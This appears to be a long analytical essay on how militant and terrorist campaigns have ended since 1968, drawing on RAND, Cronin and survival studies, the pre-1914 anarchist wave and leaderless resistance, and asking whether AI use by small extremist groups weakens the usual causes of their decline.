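# How Militant Campaigns End, and What That Implies for Containing Extremists Who Use AI

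## What counts as the end of a militant campaign?

A militant group is a non-state organisation that uses violence for political, social or religious ends. Hundreds have formed and ended since the late 1960s. Some ended when police arrested their members, others signed agreements with the governments they had fought, many broke up over internal disputes or lost their followers, and a few won. Political scientists began to compare these endings systematically only in the 2000s, mostly with al-Qaeda in mind.

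The groups studied needed people to raise money, write leaflets, find safe houses and look after recruits, and each extra person gave the authorities another way into the group. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that work for anyone who asks. Whether the old causes of decline would still stop a handful of extremists, or a single one, who used AI in place of comrades depends first on what counts as the end of a campaign.

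### Groups, campaigns and endings

Most of the research uses the term "terrorist groups." *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008), a study of 648 groups for the American research institute RAND, defines terrorism as politically motivated violence against noncombatants that aims to frighten a wider audience. Under its definition, a terrorist group must also have some command structure, however loose. *How Terrorism Ends* (Cronin 2009), the best-known book on the subject, also limits the term "terrorism" to attacks on noncombatants.

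Restricting "terrorism" to attacks on civilians makes some attacks hard to classify. In the *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (2011) by Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, the historian Richard English imagined a bomb in a building that housed both soldiers and civilians, and asked whether it made sense to count only some of those killed as victims of terrorism. In her reply, Cronin kept the narrow meaning and said she did not class the 1983 bombing of the US Marine headquarters in Beirut as terrorism. The broader term "militant group" avoids this problem. A campaign, meaning a connected series of attacks by one group or movement, can then include attacks on both barracks and markets.

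Jones and Libicki concede that it is never entirely clear when a group begins or ends. They dated a group's end to the year of the earliest evidence that it no longer existed or no longer used terrorism, whatever the reason. Its members might be dead, in prison, at peace with the government or fighting under another name. When they analysed causes, they used a stricter definition, counting a group as ended only if it no longer existed and most of its members had also stopped using terrorism.

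The second half of that condition excludes splintering, in which a group breaks up but its members go on fighting in other groups. Jones and Libicki attribute splintering to competition between groups for money, safe houses and recruits, which sometimes leads members of a weak group to decide they will achieve more in a stronger one. Such a merger would look like a success for the police if we only counted the names of active groups.

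Al-Qaeda in Iraq shows how easily the end of a group can be mistaken for the end of its campaign. Jones and Libicki chose it in 2008 as one of three case studies of groups that had ended. By then it had merged into an umbrella body called the Islamic State of Iraq. Its remnants expanded into Syria and, as the Islamic State, seized Mosul in June 2014. An observer in 2008 could see that attacks under the old name had stopped, but not whether the members had stopped too. That usually takes years to establish, so any recent ending is provisional.

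Even a real ending can be violent. Cronin's earlier article, *How al-Qaida Ends* (2006), warned that terrorist organisations are often most dangerous in their final stages, and that the outcome can range from a quiet implosion to a wider war. Graham's review of the later book picks out its warning that the "end of terrorism is not necessarily the beginning of peace". A government facing people who might do great harm in one attack may find a campaign intolerable even if it is certain to fail eventually.

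### Small groups and lone actors

Jones and Libicki sorted groups by their number of core members. Their lowest class is fewer than 100, which is what "small group" usually means in this research. That class includes both a clandestine party of ninety, with a treasurer and a newspaper, and three friends who share a flat. The question about AI arises most sharply for groups of one to ten, which the figures for small groups describe only approximately.

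The data include no lone actors, people who plan and carry out an attack without the direction or material help of a group, because inclusion requires a command structure. Jones and Libicki also assumed from the start that those who practise terrorism are "rarely loners" and usually believe they act for some larger body, such as fellow believers or a persecuted people.

Wessel (2025), in a commentary also titled *How Terrorism Ends*, argues that this has become a serious gap. According to a figure Wessel cites, lone actors carried out over 90 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West in the five years before the commentary appeared, and Cronin's account of how campaigns end does not cover them. Many have no formal tie to any organisation, and some build their own ideology from contradictory beliefs. Jones and Libicki may still be right about what such people believe, since a man who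 plans an attack alone can be convinced that he is fighting for millions.

The end of a campaign also means something different when the group is one person. Somebody who attacks once and then dies or goes to prison has hardly waged a campaign, but the movement or online circle that produces the next attacker carries on. The two questions are then whether a given person can be stopped and whether new attackers will stop emerging. Research on organised groups bears mainly on the first, because a group that loses its members usually loses its capacity to act, whereas a movement can lose any number of lone attackers and continue.

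### Cronin's triad and six pathways

Cronin based her book on a database of 457 groups, several dozen case studies and a history of modern terrorism, and meant each to check the other two. She starts from the idea that a campaign involves a "triad" of group, government and audience. The group and the government compete for legitimacy with the audience, whose reaction strongly influences which of them prevails.

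Wessel illustrates this with Cronin's treatment of Hamas, whose attacks provoke the Israeli government into strikes that damage the government's legitimacy among Palestinians and abroad. The strikes also bring Hamas recruits. Provoking a heavy response may therefore be part of a group's strategy. The audience here includes everyone watching, but the part that matters more for a group's survival is its constituency, the people it claims to fight for and may rely on for money, shelter, recruits and silence.

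Cronin distinguishes six pathways by which campaigns end. In decapitation, the state captures or kills the group's top leader, as Peru did when it arrested Abimael Guzmán of the Shining Path. In negotiation, the group enters a legitimate political process, as the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) did in Northern Ireland. In success, the group achieves its aims, which happens rarely and usually with the help of larger political changes. For example, the African National Congress saw apartheid fall as the Cold War was ending. In failure, the group collapses from within or loses public support, often through backlash against its own violence. In repression, the state defeats the group with overwhelming force, as Russia did to the revolutionaries of Narodnaya Volya in the nineteenth century. In reorientation, the group moves into another activity, such as ordinary crime or full insurgency.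 A standard example is FARC in Colombia, which came to put the cocaine trade ahead of communism.

These pathways overlap, and the IRA appears in more than one chapter of Cronin's book. To produce totals, Jones and Libicki had to assign each group a single main cause, the one they judged decisive. Such judgements can be wrong when the evidence is secret. John Schindler, a former US intelligence officer, argued in Alterman and colleagues that Algeria's military intelligence service had penetrated the Armed Islamic Group (GIA) in the 1990s and steered some of its massacres to discredit it. If he is right, the GIA's apparent self-destruction through backlash was in good part the result of infiltration. Cronin answered that her book had reported the suspicion and that pursuing it further would not have changed her conclusions. That may be true of her six-pathway scheme, but the uncertainty matters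 more when estimating how much each cause contributed.

In the same roundtable, the political scientist Max Abrahms took the book to support the view that stopping terrorists requires knowing why they turned to terrorism. Cronin disagreed. She said that in the hundreds of groups she had examined, the original causes almost never lasted through the group's life and brought about its end, because launching a campaign permanently changes the political landscape. On this view, those trying to stop a group should study what keeps it going.

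### AI-enabled actors

An AI-enabled actor is a person or group using AI for work that would otherwise take more people, skill, money or time. This definition follows *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They expect AI to let individuals and smaller groups do tasks that once required larger organisations, though they expect the effects to build gradually. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

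Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, are more sceptical. In the cases known by the spring of 2026, they found that AI had made extremists' existing activities more efficient, with little sign of new capabilities. This is a reasonable argument against alarm about novel weapons, but it is less useful for judging how campaigns end. If AI lets one person do in an evening what used to occupy four, that is not a new capability, but it removes three people who might have talked to the police.

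### What each cause of decline exploits

Every cause of decline that a government can hope to use affects something the group depends on. Infiltration, which means placing informants or undercover officers in a group or turning its members, exploits the group's need for other people. Decapitation exploits its need for a leader. Loss of popular support hurts a group to the extent that it relies on a sympathetic population.

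Negotiation can work only if the group wants something that a state can grant. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrower goals were more likely to reach a settlement. Researchers dispute whether political goals motivate members at all. In Alterman and colleagues, Abrahms contrasts a "strategic" model, in which people join to win concessions, with a "natural systems" model, in which they join for the excitement and fellowship of a close-knit unit, and reads the evidence as favouring the second. If Abrahms is right, a government's offer gives members little that they value, while a quarrel among them can end the group.

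For each of these dependences AI might remove it, leave it as it was, or put a new one in its place.

| Cause of decline | What it exploits | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration and arrest | The need for other people, any of whom may inform | Can AI do the work for which a group had to bring those people in? |
| Decapitation | The need for a leader who plans, decides and inspires | Can AI supply the planning or the encouragement? |
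| Loss of popular support | The need for a constituency's money, shelter, recruits and silence | Can AI make up for what the constituency provided? |
| Negotiation | The wish for something a state can grant | Does AI bring in people whose aims no state could meet? |
| Collapse from within | The members' need for one another's trust and commitment | Can AI sustain a person's resolve where comrades once did? |

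The other endings in Cronin's scheme need less attention here. Success is the outcome that containment is meant to prevent. Repressing a handful of people means finding and arresting them, and a group that small has too few members to reorient into an insurgency.

Propaganda shows how the test works. CSIS describes how an extremist organisation that wanted to reach readers abroad once needed printing presses, secret distribution, translators and a dedicated media operation. Each translator was a possible informant, and translation software removes the need for them. But CSIS judges that advanced operations still require trust, coordination, money and practical experience, and that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". Using AI may also expose militants in a new way, through a company's records. Glazzard and colleagues point out that a militant's use of AI may give the authorities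 advance warning or leave them evidence.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) now uses the category "nihilistic violent extremist" for people whose violence comes from hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. CSIS observes that many of them have no constituents, so they never had popular support to lose. They lack it because of their aims, and would lack it even if they had never used a computer.

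Lone actors were hard for states to reach before AI. A man who planned an attack by himself in 1995 had no leader for the state to capture and no accomplice for it to recruit as an informant. A loner who uses AI looks much harder to reach than the IRA, but most of that difference comes from being alone. The fairer comparison is with a loner without AI, who was just as hard to reach but could do less. AI makes a difference when it lets a group stay small that would otherwise have had to recruit, or when it makes people who would have acted alone anyway more capable.

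## How have militant groups ended since 1968?

Political scientists have counted the endings of militant groups several times, and they most often cite the totals from Jones and Libicki. Working mainly from a RAND database of terrorist incidents, Jones and Libicki listed 648 groups that existed at some point between 1968 and 2006. In 2006, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered, and 268 had ended, meaning that most of their members had given up terrorism.

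| Position in 2006 | Groups | Share of all 648 | Share of the 268 strict endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 38% | – |
| Splintered | 136 | 21% | – |
| Ended through politics | 114 | 18% | 43% |
| Ended through policing | 107 | 17% | 40% |
| Ended in victory | 27 | 4% | 10% |
| Ended through military force | 20 | 3% | 7% |

The figures usually cited, 43 per cent for politics and 40 per cent for policing, exclude groups that splintered, which was the most common way for a group to disappear. Of the 404 groups that stopped operating under their own names, 136 (34 per cent) splintered, and their members kept fighting. (A footnote in the study gives 28 per cent, which is an arithmetical error.)

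### Policing, politics and victory

Jones and Libicki use "policing" to mean police and intelligence services collecting information, penetrating cells and arresting key members. One of their American examples, the United Freedom Front, claimed about ten bombings of corporate and military targets around New York. Police arrested all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985. The Black Liberation Army, which former Black Panthers formed in 1971, was somewhat larger and ambushed police officers about 20 times. The authorities had jailed 18 members by 1974, and the remaining members carried out only a few more attacks after that.

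Arrests on this scale end a small group because they remove nearly everyone who can act, but they may come late. Both American groups had attacked repeatedly before the police caught them, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that is the study's main example of policing, had already attacked the Tokyo subway. The RAND totals show how groups ended but not how much harm they did first.

The best-known groups in the "politics" category negotiated settlements. The FMLN in El Salvador began to disarm after the peace accords of January 1992. RENAMO in Mozambique signed an agreement the same year and won 112 seats in the national assembly in 1994. The category also includes groups that returned to peaceful protest without a peace deal. Jones and Libicki mention Gracchus Babeuf, which carried out several attacks in France in 1990 and 1991 over the Gulf War and policy towards Libya, and a group that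 bombed a Chrysler dealership in Germany in 1995 over the imprisonment of the American journalist Mumia Abu-Jamal. These groups presumably stopped because violence no longer seemed worth the trouble.

That second route is much more relevant to groups of one to ten people, but it is easy to miss. Berry (2020), in *A Peaceful End?*, a master's thesis at the University of Arkansas, cites the RAND study as showing that 43 per cent of terrorist groups worldwide eventually decide to negotiate. However, the figure is a share of strict endings, and it includes groups that never negotiated. Berry's own analysis of 112 groups linked negotiated endings to the size of the group and to its having a non-violent political affiliate, such as a party, which a group of ten or fewer will rarely have.

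Cronin's figures are consistent with this. In a reply to two other researchers, written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, she estimated that about 18 per cent of groups had negotiated at all. These groups lasted 20 to 25 years on average, compared with about eight years for all groups. Only about one in ten negotiations failed outright, but most dragged on with less violence and no settlement. It seems that a group has to survive a long time before a government will negotiate with it, and most small groups don't last that long.

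The two counts of victories differ less than they appear to. Cronin found that about 5 per cent of her groups had achieved their aims by their own standards. The RAND figure is 10 per cent of strict endings but only 4 per cent of all 648 groups, which is the fairer comparison. Even 4 per cent is generous, because Jones and Libicki counted a victory whenever a group's aims came about, whether or not the group had contributed. The Armenian Resistance Group, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though it had played no part in the collapse. They concluded that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories.

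### The effect of size

Nearly two-thirds of the groups in the RAND data had fewer than 100 members at their peak. Jones and Libicki found that policing was quite effective against groups that had not reached 1,000 members and almost never ended larger ones. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Large groups also tended to end by joining the political process, while small ones tended to splinter or merge into bigger organisations.

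The study's statistical appendix tests whether a group's size matters after controlling for other factors. Its dependent variable is a composite score for how well the group did, though it is often described as how long the group lasted. Each group received the square root of its lifespan in years. If it was still active in 2006, the researchers doubled that number, up to a limit of ten. They then added ten points for a victory, two for an ending through politics or splintering, and none for defeat by police or soldiers. A group that lasted nine years would score 3 if police broke it up and 13 if it won.

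Peak size alone explained 32 per cent of the variation in these scores. No other single factor explained more than 4 per cent, and adding all the others (ideology, breadth of goals, and the income and political freedom of the host country) raised the total only to 34. Size predicts the scores so well partly because very large groups win more often, and a victory earns as many points as a hundred years of survival. The 32 per cent is therefore not the share of variation in lifespan that size explains.

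Long survival may be a cause of a group's size as well as a result of it. As Jones and Libicki acknowledge, a group that survives for twenty years has had twenty years to recruit. The regression also does not distinguish between groups of different sizes within the smallest size class.

These figures are therefore hard to apply to a small group that uses AI. Members bring a group money and skills and can replace people it loses, but they also expose it to informers. In the past, a group's resources and its exposure to informers both grew with its membership, so small groups were easy to break up and also weak. If AI gave five people some of the capacity that used to take fifty, there would still be only five people to arrest, but the past weakness of small groups would be a poor guide to the harm they could do. The RAND data cannot separate the effects of size and capacity, because no group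 in them had few members and capacity supplied by AI.

### Goals, religion and rich countries

Jones and Libicki ranked goals from narrow to broad: keeping the status quo, changing a policy, changing a territory, changing a regime, building an empire across several countries, and remaking society. They give two reasons why political endings are rare among groups with broad goals. The first is that a government can make concessions on a policy more easily than on the whole social order. The second is harder to follow, because they write in one passage that narrow goals make groups readier to give up violence and in another that broad goals do.

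Small groups tended to have modest aims. Almost 30 per cent of those with fewer than 100 members wanted only a change of policy, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of larger groups. This probably helps explain why some small groups stopped so readily. Members of a group that bombs a car dealership over one prisoner have lives to return to, and they can go on campaigning for him by other means. It would be unwise to expect the same of people who want society to collapse. According to the study, no group that sought an empire or a social revolution won, but a group can fail to win without giving up.

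Religious groups were much harder to end. By 2006, 62 per cent of all groups had ended, counting those that splintered, but only 32 per cent of religious ones had. Religious groups were younger, with a median starting year of 1997 against 1988 for the rest, which alone could explain the gap. Jones and Libicki therefore compared groups that had started at about the same time, and the religious ones were still more likely to survive. Of the 45 religious groups that ended, 26 splintered, policing ended 13, military force ended three, three turned to politics, and none won. Excluding the groups that splintered, policing accounts for 13 of 19 endings, a far higher share than among groups in general, though the number of cases is small.

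Of the 96 groups in rich countries that ended in the strict sense, 92 did so through policing or politics, and the other four through victory or military force. Nearly 40 per cent of all the small groups operated in high-income countries, but only two of the 30 largest did. Rich countries tend to be stable democracies, which may make large violent movements less likely. Their news media may also report tiny groups that would go unnoticed elsewhere, and the RAND database relied on media reports. For a few extremists using AI in Europe or North America, these 96 endings are the nearest thing to a historical precedent.

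### Why armies rarely end small groups

Only 20 groups in the RAND data ended mainly through military force, and 70 per cent of those had more than 100 members, which leaves about six smaller groups in nearly four decades. Jones and Libicki argue that armies need an organised force to fight. Most militant groups never field one, and if soldiers occupy an area where such a group operates, it can move elsewhere. Precision weapons have not solved the problem. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan after the bombing of two of its embassies in East Africa, with no discernible effect on al-Qaeda. Heavy force can also bring a group new recruits, as Cronin argued of Hamas.

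Force worked better against groups that had grown into insurgencies. The study defines an insurgency as a conflict to overthrow or secede from a government in which more than 1,000 people have died, including at least 100 on each side. In 2000, Britain sent about 4,500 soldiers and an aircraft carrier to Sierra Leone, where they were pivotal in defeating the Revolutionary United Front. The study gives inconsistent figures for how often force ended such groups, 25 per cent and 19 per cent, but both are well above the 7 per cent for groups overall.

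These percentages show what share of endings each cause produced, not how often each method worked when governments tried it. An army that fights twenty of the strongest groups and beats five may be doing well, even if policing ends a hundred weaker ones. The percentages also don't show how often policing failed, and police were looking for most of the 244 groups still active in 2006. The argument against using soldiers to deal with a handful of people in a rented flat hardly depends on statistics. Somebody has to find the flat, but then a few armed police officers can usually make the arrests.

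### How long do groups last?

Many small groups may end before any government develops a strategy against them. For years the standard figure came from the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote in a 1992 encyclopedia article that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year". Dozens of later studies repeated it, often without the "perhaps". Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups in 2004, but most of those who cited him didn't notice.

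Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked the 90 per cent figure against the eight largest global lists of groups and found that none supported it. The share of groups that did not survive beyond their first year ranged from 25 per cent in Jones and Libicki's list to 74 per cent in one by Laura Dugan, and averaged 52 per cent. The lists also did not support Rapoport's narrower claim about left-wing groups. In the four lists that recorded motives, between 29 and 67 per cent of left-wing groups failed in their first year, a higher share than among religious or ethnic groups but well below 90 per cent.

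The range matters more than the average because the figures vary with the source of the data. The three lowest, between 25 and 28 per cent, came from lists of about 600 groups that used RAND data. The three highest, between 68 and 74 per cent, came from lists of over 2,000 groups drawn from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a record of attacks kept at the University of Maryland. Phillips suspects that the shorter lists miss small, short-lived groups. The longer lists may include entries that are not groups, such as aliases, cells of larger organisations, drug cartels and lone actors who claimed their attacks under an invented name.

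The choice of definition can raise the average lifespan much more than that. In a post for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Phillips compared samples of different sizes and found that narrower definitions usually went with longer-lived groups. The smallest sample was the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations, whose groups had survived for 21 years on average. Cronin's average of eight years also comes from a selective list, which left out groups below a minimum number of attacks, as did Bryan Price's data on the killing and capture of leaders. The longer lists are more useful for studying groups of one to ten people, despite their clutter, because they include groups that attacked once and vanished.

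Many groups that survive their first year still end before their tenth. The share is 62 per cent in Jones and Libicki's data and 78 per cent in Dugan's, but only 35 per cent in a list by Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, even though that list drew partly on Jones and Libicki's. One difference is that Gaibulloev and Sandler removed cases where RAND had listed variations of one group's name as separate groups.

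Newer work mostly uses survival analysis. This method estimates a hazard rate, which is the chance that an active group will end in the next short period, such as a year. Its advantage is that it can include groups that have not ended yet. If a group was founded in 1996 and was still active in 2006, survival analysis can record that it lasted at least ten years without counting it as having ended in 2006.

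According to Berry's summary of this research, Brock Blomberg and colleagues found that young groups were more likely to end than established ones, and that groups lasted longer in populous countries and when they had religious motives. Joseph Young and Dugan found that groups survived longer where they had fewer rivals, and that the most active group in a given setting was the most likely to last. The finding on age is the most useful for containment. If groups are most likely to collapse early, a group that survives its early period has already avoided much of what usually ends groups. AI might help a group survive that period by making up for missing skills or money, though none of these studies tested that.

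The findings on ideology are less settled. Jones and Libicki's regression showed no connection between ideology and how a group fared, whereas several survival studies found that religious or ethnic groups lasted longer. Phillips (2016) reviewed ten quantitative studies in *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* and describes the overall results on ideology as mixed, but found that group size was among the factors repeatedly associated with longevity. The ten studies are not fully independent tests, since researchers in this field often reuse one another's lists of groups, particularly Jones and Libicki's.

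Miller's *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism* examines 2,437 organisations that carried out attacks between 1970 and 2013, 71 per cent of which did not last beyond a year. She notes that any such count has to define what qualifies as an organisation and what qualifies as having stopped. An attack database records a group's last known attack, which doesn't show whether the group dissolved that week or spent the next three years planning.

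Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020), in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016*, also linked their data to the GTD but kept only 760 groups. They recorded each group's peak size and, if it had ended, how. Their record of endings extends ten years beyond RAND's.

Terrorism changed a great deal after Jones and Libicki stopped counting. Wessel points out that nobody maintains the RAND database any more, while the GTD now covers more than 200,000 attacks up to mid-2021. It shows attacks rising to a record in 2014 and then falling steeply. The number of groups active in a given year peaked in 2016 and also fell. Wessel infers that many groups have ended recently and asks whether they ended for the same reasons as before. The inference is probably right, although a group that drops out of the yearly figures may only have paused. The question about reasons is still open,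 and it cannot be settled with the RAND totals, which only include endings from before mid-2007.

### One cause for each group

Jones and Libicki knew that groups typically end through a combination of causes. They coded only one for each group because governments with limited resources need to know where to concentrate them, which is reasonable. But the result depends heavily on which causes are on the list, and theirs doesn't include the loss of a leader. If police caught the leader, the ending counted as policing, and if soldiers killed him, it counted as military force.

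Leonard Weinberg and Arie Perliger made the opposite choice in a 2010 article on 232 groups. They attributed 30.6 per cent of endings, or 71 groups, to the capture or killing of leaders, and their chart had no entry for negotiation. Decapitation therefore accounts for almost a third of endings in their count but is not listed as a cause in the other. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because when police arrest a leader and the group falls apart, the ending can be correctly attributed to either policing or decapitation.

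The RAND data has no category for groups that ended because they lost popular support. Jones and Libicki describe this loss as one of the most important disadvantages of terrorism and say it can push a group towards giving up violence. When a group's sympathisers turn against it, the ending counts as politics if the group lays down its arms, and as policing if the sympathisers call the police. No one can work out from these figures how often backlash was decisive, so its absence from the table is not evidence that it was rare.

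The line between politics and policing is also blurred. Effective policing can make terrorism so dangerous and unrewarding that members quit without being caught, and the two researchers acknowledge that politics cannot always be separated from policing. They discuss Italy's offer of shorter sentences to militants who informed on their comrades under politics, though its purpose was to help the government dismantle the groups. The gap between 43 per cent for politics and 40 per cent for policing is much too small to support any conclusion.

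Other errors come from groups that never entered the data, and these gaps are widest among the smallest groups. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, warn that completed attacks are an imperfect measure of terrorist activity because plots often derail, a problem they call "plot attrition". A cell that police arrest before its first attack may leave no trace in a database of incidents, and the same is true of a few friends who discuss a bombing and then lose their nerve. Such omissions understate what policing achieves and how often people give up unprompted. The RAND database also tracked only international incidents until 1998, so for its first three decades a small group that attacked only at home was easier to miss. Lone actors are absent by definition, apart from any who passed themselves off as groups.

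Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in response to Weinberg and Perliger, Cronin also criticised the practice of treating the causes of a group's end as mutually exclusive, and the belief that frequencies provide a solid basis for conclusions about a specific threat. A method that ended 40 per cent of past groups does not have a 40 per cent chance of ending the next one, because its success depends on whether that group resembles those on which the method worked. Judging this takes knowledge of the group's cause, structure and setting. Cronin had seen Weinberg and Perliger's chart circulating on military blogs without the article, and warned that policies drawn from such figures risked being "wrong, or even dangerous".

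Cronin is right about the individual case, and her point applies even more to AI-enabled actors, who differ from past groups in the respect that matters. But studying one group, or even five, makes it very hard to tell a cause from a coincidence, as Jones and Libicki argue. Case studies also tend to concentrate on groups that lasted for decades, as Phillips notes, while around half of all groups may not last beyond a year. Without counting groups, researchers would still accept the 90 per cent figure. Cronin herself relies on counts when she says that few groups negotiate and fewer succeed.

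The totals are most trustworthy where the choice of labels makes little difference. Victory is rare in both Cronin's count and RAND's. In all eight lists that Phillips compared, at least a substantial minority of groups failed within a year. In rich countries, 92 of the 96 groups that ended did so through policing, meaning the police caught their members, or through politics, meaning the members stopped. Moving a group between the two labels would not change that total. For many of these groups, the prospect of being caught probably contributed to members' decision to stop.

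## How did movements without leaders decline?

The counts of how groups ended leave out attackers who belong to no organisation, so evidence about what becomes of scattered attackers with a common cause has to come from individual movements. The closest precedent for such people gaining a new technology is the wave of anarchist attacks that followed the invention of dynamite. In two later cases, the Earth Liberation Front and the online network Terrorgram, supporters found and encouraged one another in ways more like those of today, though neither depended on a new weapon.

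### Anarchists and dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for civil engineering, and almost anyone could buy it. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) gives a price of 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Nobel's patents did little to control its spread. Boyd Brown writes in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, that there were soon as many as 125 varieties and that governments were reluctant to restrict a product that mines and railways wanted.

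Cronin holds that dynamite set off the first global wave of modern terrorism. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the view that access to dynamite mattered, but manufacturers presumably built their factories near mines and industrial towns, where workers and employers were already in conflict. The distances alone therefore can't show how much of the violence dynamite caused.

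The attackers shared a belief that the state was a source of oppression, and many accepted "propaganda by the deed", the idea that violent acts would spread the cause better than words, but few belonged to the same organisation. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) puts the number of violent anarchist incidents in the hundreds at least, and attributes fewer than a handful to large conspiracies. Lone individuals or very small groups carried out the rest, and they were much harder for the police to find. In 1874, spies infiltrated the anarchists who were planning a revolt in north-central Italy, and the government arrested key leaders in advance. But when somebody bombed the Italian parliament and two ministries in 1894, killing two people, the police never learned who it was.

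Newspapers partly took the place of an organisation by spreading news of attacks and plots. Leon Czolgosz, who shot the US president William McKinley in September 1901, had few links to other anarchists. He had lost his job in a strike, taken to reading radical journals, and become fascinated by press reports of Gaetano Bresci, the anarchist who killed King Umberto of Italy in 1900. A few months before the shooting, Czolgosz asked the treasurer of an anarchist association in Cleveland about rumours of a similar plot, which he admitted he had read about in "some capitalist paper".

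Outside Russia, anarchist terrorism killed few people. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 deaths and about 500 injuries between 1880 and 1914, or about five deaths a year. In Russia, where anarchist terrorism began only with the revolution of 1905, political killings took about 4,000 lives in 1906 and 1907 alone. If the historian Anna Geifman's estimates are right, anarchists committed at least half of those killings. Dynamite was available both inside and outside Russia, but in Russia state authority had temporarily collapsed.

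The most famous attacks did not require dynamite either. Anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, and Jensen writes that they often found the dagger and the pistol more practical than explosives.

### Why attacks fell in Italy and France but not in Spain

After an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elizabeth of Austria in Switzerland in September 1898, governments met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism, where police officials held secret meetings and agreed to exchange more information. In 1904 ten states signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg on expelling anarchists and sharing intelligence about them. Spain joined a few months later, while Italy, France and Britain stayed out. Yet anarchist violence faded in Italy and France after 1900 and continued in Spain, so the protocol can't have been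 decisive. Jensen could not point to a specific attack that either agreement had stopped.

Ordinary police work has a better record. After King Umberto's murder, Italy sent officers to cities such as New York, Buenos Aires and London to hire informers among Italian emigrants. In June 1906 Italian police found bombs in an anarchist barber's shop in Ancona and more beside a railway line the king was due to travel on. In 1911, with help from consuls abroad, they arrested three anarchists who apparently meant to attack him. Using informers sometimes backfired. An Italian officer in London paid an informer named Rubino and later dismissed him. Rubino then used the money to buy a revolver and shoot at King Leopold of Belgium. In Barcelona, the informer Joan Rull planted some of the bombs he was supposed to help the police find.

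Mass repression did the most obvious harm. In June 1896 a bomb killed twelve people at a religious procession in Barcelona. The police had no evidence of who was responsible, but the government declared martial law and arrested more than 400 people. Guards at the Montjuich fortress tortured prisoners to extract confessions, and a military court condemned five anarchists to death. According to Jensen, almost certainly none of the five had done it. The Italian anarchist Michele Angiolillo saw the torture marks on a released prisoner, travelled to Spain and killed the prime minister in August 1897.

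Anarchist attacks in Spain then stopped for more than five years, until January 1903. Jensen attributes this partly to repression, and also to economic recovery, some laws favourable to workers and lighter sentences for the surviving prisoners. The evidence that torture provoked revenge is unusually direct, because it concerns one man whose motive is known. It is much harder to establish whether the arrests also kept other people from attacking.

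Jensen thinks politics mattered more than policing. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian government from 1901 to 1914, tolerated unions and strikes, which gave discontented workers another outlet. He also refused to pass special laws against anarchists and tried to deny them publicity. When Antonio D'Alba shot at the king in 1912, Giolitti told parliament about D'Alba's criminal record but left out his anarchism. D'Alba received thirty years in prison and inspired no revenge attacks. In France, too, anarchists moved into the unions from the mid-1890s. In Spain, by contrast, unions were weak, and anarchists did not found their main federation, the CNT, until 1910–11.

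Later events in Spain complicate the idea that unions reduced violence. The CNT grew to hundreds of thousands of members in 1917 and 1918, and Barcelona's most violent years followed immediately. Between January 1919 and December 1923, gunmen siding with the anarchists or with the employers and authorities killed over 700 people. Unions probably drew people away from violence only where employers and the state allowed unions to achieve something.

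Hammes, following Cronin, credits the regulation of explosives with reducing bombings in Europe. The dates offer limited support for this, because Britain, Germany, Austria and Belgium passed explosives laws between 1883 and 1886, before the far more violent 1890s. Those laws punished criminal use, and tighter control over sales may have had more effect. Hammes says bombings continued in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite effectively, until the country dealt with their social causes. If so, a movement without leaders can decline while its weapon is still on sale.

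The First World War did not end the violence either. It broke up much of the police cooperation, and anarchists carried out some of their deadliest attacks in the disorder that followed. A bomb in Wall Street in September 1920 killed more than 30 people, and another in a Milan theatre in 1921 killed 21. In most countries, attacks died out only after the mid-1920s. Jensen attributes this to returning prosperity and stability, and to dictatorships that crushed the anarchists in Russia, Italy and Spain. Newspapers had meanwhile begun to treat the Bolsheviks, rather than the anarchists, as the great threat to society.

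Protection of likely targets also improved. The US Secret Service took over guarding the president after 1901, and Jensen thinks McKinley would very likely have survived under the later rules. He doubts that the police could have identified Czolgosz or similar loners beforehand. Bodyguards did not need to identify attackers in advance, but they could protect only a few prominent people.

### The argument for leaderless resistance

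The anarchists avoided central command on principle. Later extremists recommended this as a defence against the police, and the best-known argument came from Louis Beam, a member of the Ku Klux Klan. In *Leaderless Resistance*, Beam (1983) hoped that "somehow the few can do what the many have not". He called conventional secret armies "sitting ducks for enemy infiltration", in a passage reproduced in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Louis Beam* (2010). Instead, he proposed many "phantom cells" with no central direction. Beam expected the cells to act in similar ways without orders, because their members would react alike to the same events.

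Beam did not invent the method, which a scholarly article also titled *'Leaderless Resistance'* traces to the National Socialist Liberation Front, an American neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s. The scholar George Michael, quoted by the think tank FDD (2010), says that an October 1992 meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, popularised it. Beam was a featured speaker there. He called leaderless resistance "a child of necessity" and presented it as the only way to keep the government from crushing the movement, which is a weaker claim than saying that it could win.

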